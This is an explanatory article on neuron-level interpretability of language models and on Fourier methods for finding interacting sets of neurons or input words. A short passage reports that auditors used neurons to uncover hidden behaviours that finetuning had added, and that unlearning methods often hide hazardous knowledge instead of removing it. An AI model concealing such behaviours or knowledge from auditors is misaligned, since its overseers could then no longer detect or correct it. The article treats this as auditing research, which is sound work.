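The neuron then adds $a\,w_{\text{out}}$ to the residual stream, where $w_{\text{out}}$ is a fixed vector specific to that neuron. When the gate is open, $a$ can be positive or negative, and the two signs may have quite different uses. Older methods that looked only for the highest activations would have missed the negative ones. The choice of which sign to call positive is arbitrary, because flipping the signs of both $w_{\text{up}}$ and $w_{\text{out}}$ leaves the network's behaviour unchanged.

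Counting poles instead of neurons makes the result look somewhat better. If 90% of poles have one job, and a neuron's two poles are independent, then about 81% of neurons have one job at each pole. Most of those neurons still have two jobs, so "one job per pole" is a weaker claim than "one meaning per neuron". This isn't a serious objection to reading neurons, since the sign of the activation shows which job is active.

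Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on how weak an activation has to be before one ignores it, and on what counts as one thing. A neuron for Donald Trump, for example, also activates weakly for MAGA hats and people around Trump. A neuron for the Titanic seemed to respond to unrelated things until he noticed that it often fires when the next word is "boat", which the tool had missed because it looked only at the preceding text. If one counts only strong activations, he puts the share of non-arbitrary neurons closer to 97%, based on small samples. The rise from 1.7% to 90% is therefore due partly to better tools and a looser definition, as well as to the change of model.

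### How many activations the model needs

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, strengthened the case in the Goodfire paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026). They worked mainly with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In such a model, each layer's neurons are grouped into experts, and a small component called a router picks a few experts for each token (a word or piece of a word).

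Tigges and colleagues first tested whether a few strong activations account for most of the neurons' effect on the model's predictions. If thousands of weak ones mattered just as much, labels for the strong ones would be of little use. For each token, they zeroed the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts and kept the rest. The model's loss, which measures how far off its predictions are, rose by 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd.

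This is consistent with DeepMind's 2018 finding that readable neurons in image classifiers matter no more than confusing ones. DeepMind compared different neurons, while Tigges and colleagues compare strong and weak activations of the same neuron.

Average loss is a crude measure, though, because a model can get worse at something rare and difficult while its predictions of ordinary text hardly change. Tigges and colleagues devote part of the paper to restoring the model's reasoning with "double-negative" activations, where both sums are negative (the table's last row). This suggests some activations matter more for reasoning than their size indicates.

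The strongest reply to the sparsity result was *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), which allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep. It found that Goodfire's headline figure, 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, left out another expert that is always on and that Goodfire had left untouched. With that expert included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, or 12% if all of them are ranked together.

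The other problem is scale. In all four families of ordinary (not mixture-of-experts) models, larger models needed more neurons per token, though these were a smaller share of the model's neurons. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the number per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, while the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. The number rose about sixfold in Qwen3 and only 1.4-fold in Granite. At one label per second, reading the neurons behind a single token of the largest Gemma 3 model would take about 79 hours.

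inneratom-ai also suspects that the router deserves some of the credit. In two mixture-of-experts models, the neurons looked selective only on the tokens that the router sent them. When the team replaced the router with a simple clustering of the same tokens, the neurons looked almost as selective. The router may therefore do much of the sorting before the neurons see anything. The team hasn't run this check on Goodfire's model, where routing depends less on which token it is, so the effect may be smaller there.

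### Sorting a neuron's uses into modes

In the second part of the Goodfire paper, Tigges and colleagues turn to a neuron's role in the computation and treat similarity between the texts that trigger it as secondary. They do this because whether a neuron has one meaning or several depends on what one counts as a single concept.

When a neuron activates strongly, Tigges and colleagues trace which earlier neurons drove it and which later neurons used its output. This gives a small subcircuit around the neuron for that activation. They repeat this for many activations and cluster the subcircuits. Each cluster is a mode. Two texts about different subjects can belong to the same mode if the neuron does the same thing in both. Most neurons had either a single mode or one mode with far more causal effect than the others. One neuron, for example, has a main mode for Colorado and a rare one for tornadoes.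 Tigges and colleagues say that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

This is a good answer to the assumption that two triggers are separate features for the network if they look unrelated to a person. But it also makes the result depend on the clustering. A loose enough threshold gives any neuron one mode, and a strict enough threshold gives it as many modes as there are occasions when it fires. Comparing neurons with another kind of unit helps, because the same threshold applies to both.

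The paper's random-direction baselines test whether the finding is a product of the method, as it would be if random directions had as few modes as neurons do. Older evidence makes this unlikely. According to MIT CSAIL's page on Network Dissection, a method that matches units of image networks to labelled concepts, gradually rotating the neurons towards a random set of axes reduces interpretability.

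Random directions are an easy comparison, however, because each one blends thousands of neurons and is unlikely to have a clearer meaning than a single neuron. The directions that sparse autoencoders learn are a harder comparison, and the evidence on them conflicts. Leiphone reports Cammarata's finding that these features respond to a range several times broader than the original neurons do. But in the pilot by Zhou and colleagues, learned features passed a test of clarity far more often than neurons did. The two results come from different networks and measures. Zhou and colleagues also generated pictures only for strong activation, so the pictures would not have shown a neuron's second use at its negative end.

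### Predicting, simulating and provoking a neuron

A label is more useful if someone can predict from it alone what the neuron will do. Tigges and colleagues had AI agents experiment on neurons and write descriptions of them, then tested the descriptions in several ways.

In the detection test, a judge model uses a description of a neuron to predict whether the neuron will fire in a given passage. The judge was right 95% of the time when the alternatives were random text, which makes the test fairly easy. The description "mentions an American state" would probably be enough to pick out a Colorado neuron's passages from random text, but it would lead the judge to wrongly predict firing on passages about Utah.

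How often the judge's flags are correct also depends on how often the neuron fires. Suppose it fires in one passage out of 1,000, and the judge is wrong 5% of the time in both directions. In 1,000 passages, the judge would wrongly flag about 50 and correctly flag at most one, so only about 2% of its flags would be correct. The 95% accuracy is good evidence that the descriptions contain information, but a monitor that scans ordinary text would need much more precise descriptions.

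The simulation test is harder. The researchers ablate a neuron, which makes the model's predictions worse, and then put back activations that a judge model estimates token by token from the description. Where the neuron fires strongly, the estimates undid 73% of the damage that the best possible replacement could undo. If that replacement could undo 80 units of damage, for example, the estimates would undo about 58. That is impressive for a few words of English, but the test covers one neuron at a time, and the errors might not stay small if a whole layer were replaced with estimates.

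In input synthesis, a model uses a neuron's description to write new text that should activate the neuron. Some of this text activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens, which would be unlikely if the descriptions were wrong. But an incomplete description could easily pass this test, because it needs to include only one of the neuron's triggers. For example, a description of the "iy" neuron could pass if the model wrote text full of "diy", whether or not the description also covered "do it yourself".

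All of these tests work best on strong activations. Tigges and colleagues regard this as part of the finding, since the model depends most on those activations. The case for readable neurons therefore applies mainly to the two ends of their activation range.

### What a neuron adds

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, focus on how a neuron affects the rest of the model, whereas most labels describe what makes it fire. A neuron affects the rest of the model only by adding its fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream. However varied its triggers are, only the strength and sign of what it adds can change.

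Their example is neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It fires on a prompt about a password-cracking tool and on another about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it pushes the model towards the word "John", since the tool is called John the Ripper and tradition names the evangelist as John. The neuron looks polysemantic if one considers only what triggers it, and an existing automated description of when it fires doesn't mention John. The useful activations are negative, so the neuron promotes "John" by subtracting its vector, which is easy to miss if one looks only at positive activations.

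Shone and Dunlap read these vectors with the Jacobian lens, which translates a direction into the words it makes the model more likely to use. The technique comes from Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues' *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

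Because of the words "at once", a neuron could add one concept when its activation is positive and another when it is negative without counting towards the 1%. It could also have a dozen unrelated triggers, as long as it does the same thing for all of them. This way of counting is reasonable if the aim is to explain what the neuron did to an output. It is less helpful to someone who wants to use the neuron as a detector, because a neuron that responds to both hacking tools and Gospels is a poor detector of either.

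The finding is also limited because the lens translates everything into words. Gurnee and colleagues describe the contents a model can put into words as depending on a much larger volume of automatic processing. A neuron that helps with that processing may contribute something words can't express well. The John neuron is an easy case because it is in layer 28 of a 32-layer model, close to the end, where one would expect neurons to represent words.

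Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of them. This weakens another old objection, that a direction might stand for one thing in layer 10 and something else in layer 20, so every layer would need its own dictionary. The architecture makes the finding plausible, because every layer adds to the same running vector and later layers have to use what earlier ones added. Shone and Dunlap call this an approximately fixed basis. By this they mean only that a given direction means about the same thing wherever a neuron adds it, not that the coordinates of the residual stream have meanings of their own.

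According to Shone and Dunlap, the neurons a model uses to recall a fact generally represent concepts related to that fact, so each can still make sense on its own. Earlier researchers had found that recall seems to be spread over many neurons, which might mean that no single one can be understood. Shone and Dunlap agree that it usually takes changes to many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. The neurons form several paths to the answer, so losing one wouldn't hurt recall much. As an invented example, a model recalling who wrote the fourth Gospel might use neurons for the New Testament, for authorship and for the name John.

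### Neurons against trained tools

If neurons are readable, they should be useful without anyone having to train a second network. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), the same researchers' second post, treats a neuron as a steering vector (a vector added to the residual stream to change a model's behaviour) with a built-in condition for when to apply it. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons by their strongest examples, their descriptions and their readings under the lens.

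These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For steering, they did about as well as trained methods. The gap in detection is hard to interpret because a classifier would have an advantage even if every neuron were perfectly readable. It learns from labelled examples where the boundary of "harmful" lies, and it can combine many weak signals.

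Shone and Dunlap also compared the neurons of finetuned models with those of the originals, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that finetuning had added. They then studied "unlearning", in which developers train a model to lose hazardous knowledge, in this case about cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and examining the neurons helped to show how. These results support the view that reading neurons is useful, even if the exact percentages above turn out to be wrong and neurons don't fully explain the network.

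### Readable neurons and readable networks

Several critics think the enthusiasm went well beyond the evidence. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University thinks Cammarata's essay is little more than a hunch and makes none of the underlying problems easier. Calling it a hunch was fairer in October than it is now, because the two November publications contain measurements. His second criticism still stands if the hard problem is to explain how a model reaches its answers.

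Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings, and complained that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. His figure and Cammarata's 90% measure different things, so they don't necessarily conflict. Someone could label nine tenths of the words in a foreign legal code and still be unable to predict how a court would rule. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called the work interesting but not a significant update to the big picture. Money is also involved. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI discussed buying or partnering with Goodfire, and that OpenAI's chief executive took a particular interest in Cammarata's work.

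testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, goes back to why people wanted interpretability in the first place. One reason was that large models can behave in unexpected and harmful ways in situations nobody had tried. A description that fits a neuron on ordinary text may not fit it on the strange prompt that triggers such behaviour. Of Goodfire's tests, input synthesis comes closest to addressing this, since the agents write new text, but they write it to match a description they already have.

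Cammarata accepts that the essay is not a full solution and that it remains open how much combinations of neurons matter. This is the main question for anyone who hopes to understand a network by reading its neurons one at a time. In the earlier example, a layer has one neuron for each colour and one for each shape. If an image contains a red circle and a blue square, the neurons for "red", "blue", "circle" and "square" all fire, but they would also all fire for a blue circle and a red square. Even though every neuron is readable, a list of the active ones doesn't show which colour belongs to which shape.

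What a neuron contributes can also depend on which other neurons fire with it. For example, a model might judge short reviews of films with two neurons, one that fires when the adjective is favourable and one that fires for the word "not".

| Review | "Favourable adjective" neuron | "Not" neuron | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | on | off | favourable |
| not bad | off | on | favourable |
| bad | off | off | unfavourable |
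| not good | on | on | unfavourable |

If the four reviews are equally common, half of those with a favourable adjective get a favourable verdict, and so do half of those without one. The same is true of "not". So although both neurons are labelled correctly, someone who knew the state of only one could predict the verdict no better than chance. They could predict it every time from both states, because the verdict depends on whether the two differ.

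## Fourier coefficients over sets of neurons and how the large ones are found

Every set of neurons has a Fourier coefficient, which measures the kind of joint effect the two neurons had in the film-review example. Fourier analysis is more familiar as a way to split a sound into pure tones, but here it splits a function of on-off switches into products of switches.

### A sum over all subsets

Let $x_i = +1$ if neuron $i$ is on and $x_i = -1$ if it is off. The rest of the network, from this layer to one logit, is then a function $f$ that turns $n$ signs into a number. The researcher has to decide what "on" means. It could mean that the neuron's activation is above some threshold, or that the researcher has not ablated the neuron. Either way, the analysis ignores finer differences in how strongly the neuron fires.

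The parity of a set $S$ of neurons is the product of their signs, $\chi_S(x) = \prod_{i \in S} x_i$. It is $+1$ if an even number of them are off and $-1$ if an odd number are. The parity of the empty set is always 1. In the textbook *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, O'Donnell (2021) proves that every such $f$ is a weighted sum of parities, and that only one choice of weights works:

$$f(x) = \sum_{S} \hat f(S)\,\chi_S(x), \qquad \hat f(S) = \frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{x} f(x)\,\chi_S(x).$$

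The weight $\hat f(S)$ is the Fourier coefficient of $S$. The second formula averages the product of the output and the parity over all $2^n$ on-off patterns, so the coefficient is large if the output closely follows the parity. It works because two different parities are uncorrelated, meaning that their product averages to 0 over all patterns. For the same reason, the squared coefficients add up to the mean square of the output:

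$$\sum_S \hat f(S)^2 = \frac{1}{2^n}\sum_x f(x)^2.$$

If $f$ takes only the values $+1$ and $-1$, this total is 1, so each squared coefficient is the share of the total that comes from one set. The coefficients together form the spectrum of $f$.

### Two neurons by hand

With two neurons, there are four patterns and four sets. The last two columns of this table show two possible functions. AND is $+1$ only if both neurons are on, and "equal" is $+1$ if they are in the same state.

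| Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | $x_1x_2$ | AND | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| on | off | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| off | on | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| off | off | +1 | −1 | +1 |

The empty set's coefficient for AND is the plain average of its column, $(1-1-1-1)/4 = -\tfrac12$. For neuron 1, multiply each entry in the AND column by that row's value of $x_1$ and average, which gives $(1-1+1+1)/4 = \tfrac12$. Neuron 2 also gets $\tfrac12$, and so does the pair, because $(1+1+1-1)/4 = \tfrac12$. So

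$$\text{AND} = -\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 x_1 + \tfrac12 x_2 + \tfrac12 x_1x_2,$$

and the four squares add up to 1, as they should.

The "equal" column matches the $x_1x_2$ column, so this function is $x_1x_2$. The pair has a coefficient of 1, and each single neuron has a coefficient of 0. The verdict on the film reviews is the same function with the sign reversed, since it is favourable when the two neurons differ.

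Influence is how often flipping one neuron changes the output, counted over all patterns. O'Donnell shows that it equals the sum of the squared coefficients of every set that contains the neuron. In AND, neuron 1 has an influence of $\tfrac14 + \tfrac14 = \tfrac12$. One can check this directly, because flipping neuron 1 matters only when neuron 2 is on. In $x_1x_2$, both neurons have an influence of 1, since every flip changes the output. (For a logit, which has many possible values, influence is the average of the squared half-change, and the same sum gives it.)

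Influence therefore detects neurons that their own coefficients miss, but it doesn't show whether those neurons interact. The function $x_1 + x_2$ also gives both neurons an influence of 1, although each one acts independently.

### What Shapley values leave out

Many attribution methods, including the popular SHAP, are based on the Shapley value, a game theory method for dividing a team's winnings among its members. If all neurons are initially off and we switch them on one at a time, a neuron's Shapley value is the change in $f$ when it comes on, averaged over all possible orders.

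Because $f$ is a weighted sum of parities, it is enough to work this out for one parity $\chi_S$. Switching on a neuron outside $S$ changes nothing, and switching on a member of $S$ flips the sign. With everything off, the parity is $+1$ if $S$ has an even number of members and $-1$ if it has an odd number. With everything on, it is $+1$. The total change is therefore 0 for even-sized sets and 2 for odd-sized ones. The members of $S$ are interchangeable, so on average each of them gets an equal share of that total. Adding up all the sets gives

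$$\phi_i = 2\sum_{\substack{S \ni i \\ |S|\ \text{odd}}} \frac{\hat f(S)}{|S|}.$$

Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) derive the same result algebraically in *SPEX*, with $-2$ in place of 2 because they code a unit that is present as $-1$.

For AND, each neuron has a Shapley value of 1, which is sensible. For $x_1x_2$, both get 0. Switching on the first neuron changes the output from $+1$ to $-1$, and switching on the second changes it back, so each neuron's effects cancel over the two orders. Ranking a layer's neurons by exact Shapley values would therefore put these two at the bottom, level with neurons that do nothing, even though they completely determine the output. The Banzhaf value, which averages the effect of switching on neuron $i$ equally over all patterns of the others, is $2\hat f(\{i\})$, which is also 0 for both neurons in $x_1x_2$.

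### Sets as ANDs

Möbius coefficients describe the same function with ANDs instead of parities. Let $z_i$ be 1 if neuron $i$ is on and 0 if it is off, so that the product of the $z_i$ in a set $T$ is 1 only if all of them are on. Then

$$f = \sum_T m(T)\prod_{i\in T} z_i, \qquad m(T) = \sum_{S\subseteq T}(-1)^{|T|-|S|} f(\text{only } S \text{ on}).$$

In this form, AND becomes $-1 + 2z_1z_2$, which is easier to read than its Fourier version. The "equal" function becomes $1 - 2z_1 - 2z_2 + 4z_1z_2$, which is harder. One can convert between the two with

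$$m(T) = 2^{|T|}\sum_{S\supseteq T}(-1)^{|S|-|T|}\hat f(S).$$

The Möbius form is much more sensitive to noise than the Fourier form. Suppose each measured output of a ten-neuron function has an independent random error of about 0.1. A Fourier coefficient is an average over 1,024 outputs, so its error is about 0.003. The Möbius coefficient of all ten neurons adds and subtracts the same 1,024 outputs without dividing, so its error is about 3.2. The Möbius coefficient of a set of five neurons combines 32 outputs and has an error of about 0.57. Kang and colleagues report that an earlier search for large Möbius coefficients failed in practice for this reason. A researcher who prefers ANDs can find the large Fourier coefficients first and then convert them to Möbius form.

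### Splitting and discarding

Calculating every coefficient is feasible for 16 neurons but not for 1,000, and limiting the size of the sets doesn't help enough. Among 1,000 neurons, there are about 166 million sets of three and 8 trillion sets of five.

The Goldreich–Levin algorithm, which Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin devised for cryptography in 1989, finds the large coefficients without going through all the sets. The researcher chooses a threshold $\tau$, and the algorithm looks for every set whose coefficient is at least $\tau$ in size. The output has to lie between $-1$ and $+1$, so one would first rescale a logit. O'Donnell describes the procedure as follows:

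1. Put all $2^n$ sets in one branch.
2. Split a branch in two according to whether the sets contain the next neuron.
3. Estimate the weight of each half, which is the sum of its squared coefficients.
4. Discard a half if its estimated weight is at most $\tau^2/2$.
5. Repeat until every remaining branch contains a single set.

In an invented example, $f = 0.6\,x_1x_3 + 0.3\,x_2 + 0.1\,x_1x_2x_3$ and the threshold is 0.5. The algorithm discards any branch with a weight of 0.125 or less.

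| Split on | Sets in the branch | Weight | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | all sets with neuron 1 | 0.36 + 0.01 = 0.37 | keep |
| | all sets without it | 0.09 | discard |
| Neuron 2 | {1, 2} and {1, 2, 3} | 0.01 | discard |
| | {1} and {1, 3} | 0.36 | keep |
| Neuron 3 | {1, 3} | 0.36 | keep |
| | {1} | 0 | discard |

The algorithm finds the pair {1, 3} even though neurons 1 and 3 each have a coefficient of 0 on their own. This works because the weight of a branch is a sum of squared coefficients, which can't cancel, so a large coefficient always makes the weight of its branch large. The weight of the first branch, 0.37, is also the influence of neuron 1.

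Weighing a branch seems to require the very coefficients that the algorithm is looking for, but sampling gets around this. Suppose the algorithm has already split on some of the neurons, and the branch contains every set whose members among those neurons are exactly $S$. Choose random states $z$ for the neurons it has not yet split on. Then choose two independent random patterns, $y$ and $y'$, for the others, run the network on both with the same $z$, and compute

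$$f(y,z)\,\chi_S(y)\cdot f(y',z)\,\chi_S(y').$$

The average of this product over many draws is the branch's weight. For a fixed $z$, each half of the product averages to $\sum_T \hat f(S\cup T)\chi_T(z)$, where $T$ runs over the subsets of the neurons not yet split on. The two halves are independent, so their product averages to the square of that sum. Averaging over $z$ then removes the cross terms, again because different parities are uncorrelated, and leaves $\sum_T \hat f(S\cup T)^2$.

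With high probability, the final list contains every set whose coefficient is at least $\tau$ in absolute value and none whose coefficient is below $\tau/2$. Sets with coefficients between these bounds may or may not appear. The algorithm tolerates errors of up to $\tau^2/4$ in its estimated weights, so every surviving branch has a true weight of at least $\tau^2/4$. Since the true weights sum to at most 1, at most $4/\tau^2$ branches can survive at any time, which is 400 when $\tau = 0.1$.

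The running time grows only polynomially with the number of neurons, but the search can still be far too slow. For 1,000 neurons and a threshold of 0.1, O'Donnell's bound allows for up to 800,000 weighings. Each has to be accurate to 0.0025, which takes on the order of 160,000 samples, so the worst case is over 100 billion samples. Most searches would need far fewer, but running a large network even a million times takes a lot of computation.

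### SPEX

Kang and colleagues cut this to about 43,000 runs for 1,000 to 2,000 units. Their units are pieces of a network's input, such as the words of a film review, rather than neurons, but the mathematics is the same. For a given review, $x_i$ indicates whether the researcher keeps or masks word $i$, and $f$ is the network's score for the masked text. In "Her acting never fails to impress", their method, SPEX, finds a joint effect of "never" and "fails". Methods that score each word separately credit both words for the network's positive score.

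Goldreich–Levin uses earlier measurements to choose the next ones, while SPEX fixes all its masks in advance. SPEX relies on the assumptions that few coefficients are large and that those belong to small sets.

SPEX starts with eight random masks and forms all 256 combinations of them. On so few patterns, many parities take the same values, so the $2^n$ coefficients are grouped into 256 sums. If only 80 coefficients are large and they fall into the sums roughly at random, about 73% of them share their sum with no other large coefficient. SPEX can measure the size of such a coefficient but can't yet identify which set it belongs to.

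To find out, SPEX repeats the 256 runs with a chosen group of words flipped, so that masked words in the group become visible and visible ones masked. This reverses the sign of a coefficient if its set contains an odd number of the flipped words. Suppose there are eight words and the unknown set has a single member. If flipping words 2, 4, 6 and 8 reverses the sign, flipping 3, 4, 7 and 8 doesn't, and flipping 5, 6, 7 and 8 does, then the member must be word 6.

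Larger sets need more groups, and noise can make some signs wrong. Kang and colleagues therefore take their groups from a BCH code, a type of error-correcting code. Their version can identify a set if the number of members plus the number of wrong signs is at most five. SPEX then subtracts each coefficient it has found from the sums that contain it, which can leave another coefficient on its own, and tries again. It uses three separate collections of 256 masks, because two coefficients that share a sum in one collection probably won't in another. For the longest inputs, each collection needs 55 flipped versions as well as the original, which makes $3 \times 256 \times 56 = 43{,}008$ runs.

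Kang and colleagues tested the recovered coefficients by using them to predict the network's output when random words were masked. They measured accuracy by $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always predicting the average output.

| Task and input size | Coefficients found, on average | $R^2$ of SPEX | $R^2$ of the best method that scores units separately |
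|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 32–63 words | 150 | 0.93 | 0.68 |
| Film reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 82 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Questions about a passage, 512–1,023 words | 36 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Questions across several articles, 64–127 sentences | 73 | 0.63 | 0.53 |

On long reviews, 82 numbers predict an impressive 71% of the variation over more than $2^{1000}$ possible maskings. Separate scores for the words already predict 59%, so the joint effects add only 12 percentage points. They add much more on short reviews, though most of that seems to come from pairs, since a method limited to single words and pairs reaches 0.90. The test also uses texts with about half their words missing, and a network's behaviour on those may not show much about how it processes a normal review.

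Butler, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs*, describe a case where the joint effect was useful. They gave GPT-4o mini, now an old model, a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people, so nobody needs to pull the lever. The model answered correctly only 8% of the time. SHAP attributed the errors to the two occurrences of "trolley", but replacing the word with "tram" or "streetcar" had little effect. SPEX found a set of four words, both occurrences of "trolley" plus "pulling" and "lever", and replacing all four with synonyms cut the failure rate to nearly zero. This is a single example, and changing four words is a bigger intervention than changing two, so the result would be more convincing if changing four other words had made no difference.

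### ProxySPEX and attention heads

Explaining one output still takes tens of thousands of runs. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, reduced the number about tenfold by exploiting another pattern in the spectra. For film reviews and captioned images, they listed the sets with the largest coefficients and removed one member at a time from each. More than 80% of the time, the smaller set was also on the list, a pattern they call a hierarchy. The AND of two neurons has a perfect hierarchy, because the pair, both single neurons and the empty set all have large coefficients.

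ProxySPEX masks the input at random and fits gradient boosted trees to the network's outputs. These are small decision trees that the fitting procedure adds one after another, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. A tree picks one unit to split on, then another within each half, so it naturally builds larger sets out of smaller ones. The Fourier coefficients of the trees follow exactly, without running the network again. If a tree splits on unit $i$, and $R$ and $L$ are its predictions with the unit on and off, then

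$$f = \frac{R+L}{2} + x_i\,\frac{R-L}{2},$$

and one applies the same rule to $R$ and $L$ until no splits remain. About 200 coefficients were enough to match the accuracy of the full set. The saving in time was only about threefold to fivefold, since fitting the trees also takes a while.

The function $x_1x_2$ has no hierarchy. A tree that considers one split at a time gains nothing by splitting on either unit first. Butler and colleagues confirmed this weakness by showing that the trees did poorly on artificial functions made of ten random five-member parities. ProxySPEX therefore works best when the units in a group also matter individually, and it may miss the groups that single-unit scores miss completely.

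Butler and colleagues also applied the method inside a network, to the attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which move information between positions in the text. They took three neighbouring layers at a time, with 96 heads in total, and zeroed a random selection of these heads 5,000 times. The function $f$ was the model's accuracy on 120 multiple-choice questions about American history, so it measured the heads' effect over many inputs rather than on a single review. The 5,000 runs took about two and a half hours on one GPU.

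They then used the coefficients to choose which heads to keep, and tested the reduced model on the other 111 questions. It did better than models they pruned using separate scores for each head or by taking the best of 5,000 random selections. According to Butler and colleagues' 2026 article, pruning this way could make the model more accurate than the original. With 111 questions, though, chance alone can move an accuracy of around 70% by about four points, so small differences are hard to trust.

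In the first three layers, heads contributed mostly on their own. In the middle and last layers, joint effects made up more of the spectrum, and most of them were between heads in the same layer. Part of this may come from how Butler and colleagues ran the experiment. When they removed heads from a layer, they scaled up the layer's remaining output to compensate, so the effect of removing one head depended on how many others in that layer were missing. But they used the same scaling in the early layers, so it probably doesn't explain why joint effects increased with depth.

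### How concentrated is the spectrum?

All these searches assume that a few sets hold most of the weight, which is false for some simple functions. For example, 20 neurons could be grouped into ten pairs, with an output of $+1$ if the number of pairs with both neurons on is even and $-1$ if it is odd. This function is a product of ten $\pm1$-valued ANDs, each with four coefficients of size $\tfrac12$, so it has $4^{10}$ (about a million) coefficients, all of size about 0.001. Goldreich–Levin with a threshold of 0.1 would return an empty list. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that SPEX can also fail when the spectrum isn't sparse.

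Even when most coefficients are close to zero, they may together hold much of the weight. O'Donnell points out that if a function's outputs are chosen at random from $+1$ and $-1$, a typical coefficient has size $2^{-n/2}$. With 20 neurons, this is about 0.001, yet the million coefficients together hold all the weight. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) took 20 inputs for several language models, divided the strength of each joint effect by that of the strongest one, and found a few large values, with the vast majority near zero. This rules out something like a random function, whose coefficients would all be roughly similar in size, but the many tiny effects could still add up.

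The $R^2$ values in the table are better evidence, because the prediction error on random masks includes all the weight that the recovered coefficients miss. If the estimates are accurate, an $R^2$ of 0.93 means that 150 sets hold 93% of the weight, excluding the empty set's. The spectrum for short film reviews is therefore concentrated. For the other tasks in the table, the recovered coefficients miss 29–45% of the weight. The missing weight could be in larger sets, in many small coefficients or in a few large ones that SPEX failed to find, and the test can't distinguish these possibilities. The networks were also small, with at most 3 billion parameters. Butler and colleagues cite theoretical results that transformers tend to have sparse spectra and to depend mainly on small sets.

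Almost all of this evidence is about words, sentences and image patches. The experiment on heads is the closest to hidden neurons, but it covered 96 units at a time, and a layer can have thousands of neurons. The problem may also be harder for neurons, because people write sentences so that nearby words combine in familiar ways, and neurons need not combine in such an orderly way.

Even when the spectrum is concentrated, the large coefficients can miss an important function. An AND of ten neurons is $-1$ on 1,023 of its 1,024 patterns. The empty set has a coefficient of $-0.998$ and each of the others is 0.002 in magnitude, so a search would report a nearly constant function. If those ten neurons often fire together on real inputs, the AND could still be the most important thing the layer computes. The coefficients weight all on-off patterns equally, but a trained network produces only a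 tiny fraction of them, so Reing and colleagues had to modify Goldreich–Levin before applying it to hidden neurons.

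## Activation Spectroscopy, a Fourier search inside trained networks

Reing and colleagues developed Activation Spectroscopy to find important sets of neurons inside a trained network. It analyzes one layer and one logit at a time. The researcher runs the network on a dataset and records, for each example, whether each neuron in the layer was on (+1) or off (−1), along with the logit. The part of the network between the layer and the logit is the function $f$ of the previous section. The method searches for sets of neurons with large Fourier coefficients, meaning those whose parity closely follows the logit across examples.

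The Goldreich–Levin algorithm can't run on such a table without changes, because it needs outputs for on-off patterns that the network never produces and doesn't account for neurons that repeat each other. Reing and colleagues propose a fix for each problem.

### Patterns that never occur

A layer of 100 neurons has about $10^{30}$ on-off patterns, but 60,000 images can show at most 60,000 of them. A researcher could force the neurons into some other pattern and run the rest of the network, but Reing and colleagues think the result would reveal practically nothing about how the network normally works. They instead assign an output of 0 to every pattern that doesn't occur. If $D$ is the set of patterns that do occur, the coefficient of a set $S$ becomes

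$$\hat g(S) = \frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{x \in D} f(x)\,\chi_S(x).$$

Their example has five neurons, and only 4 of the 32 possible patterns occur:

| Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 | Neuron 5 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | on | on | on | +1 |
| off | off | on | on | on | +1 |
| on | off | off | off | on | −1 |
| off | on | off | off | on | −1 |

Neuron 3 matches the output in every row, so its coefficient is $4/32 = \tfrac18$, the largest possible here. Neuron 4 also matches, and so does the product $x_1x_2$. Adding neuron 5 to any of these sets changes nothing, because $x_5$ is always +1. Adding neurons 3 and 4 together to {1, 2} changes nothing either, because $x_3x_4$ is always +1. Exactly eight sets therefore tie at $\tfrac18$:

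{3}, {4}, {1, 2}, {3, 5}, {4, 5}, {1, 2, 5}, {1, 2, 3, 4} and {1, 2, 3, 4, 5}.

The other 24 coefficients are 0. Someone who saw only the last set on the list might conclude that five neurons interact in a complicated way, even though neuron 3 alone predicts the output.

(The paper has a slip at this point. It says that $x_3$ equals $x_1x_2x_4x_5$ on these rows, but that product is +1 in all four of them, while $x_3$ changes. The product that equals $x_3$ is that of all five neurons, which is probably what the authors meant.)

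When $f$ is a logit, filling in zeros also makes the coefficients of nonempty sets depend on an arbitrary zero point. Adding the same number to all of a network's logits leaves its probabilities unchanged. If all the patterns were available, adding 1 to $f$ would change only the coefficient of the empty set. In this table, adding 1 also raises the coefficient of {5} from 0 to $\tfrac18$, so neuron 5, which never changes, ties with neuron 3.

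### Neurons that repeat other neurons

The second repair deals with this by checking each neuron for redundancy before the search adds it to a set. The search rejects a neuron if its column is close to the parity of any group of neurons already in the set, or to the reverse of that parity. These groups include the empty group, whose parity is always +1.

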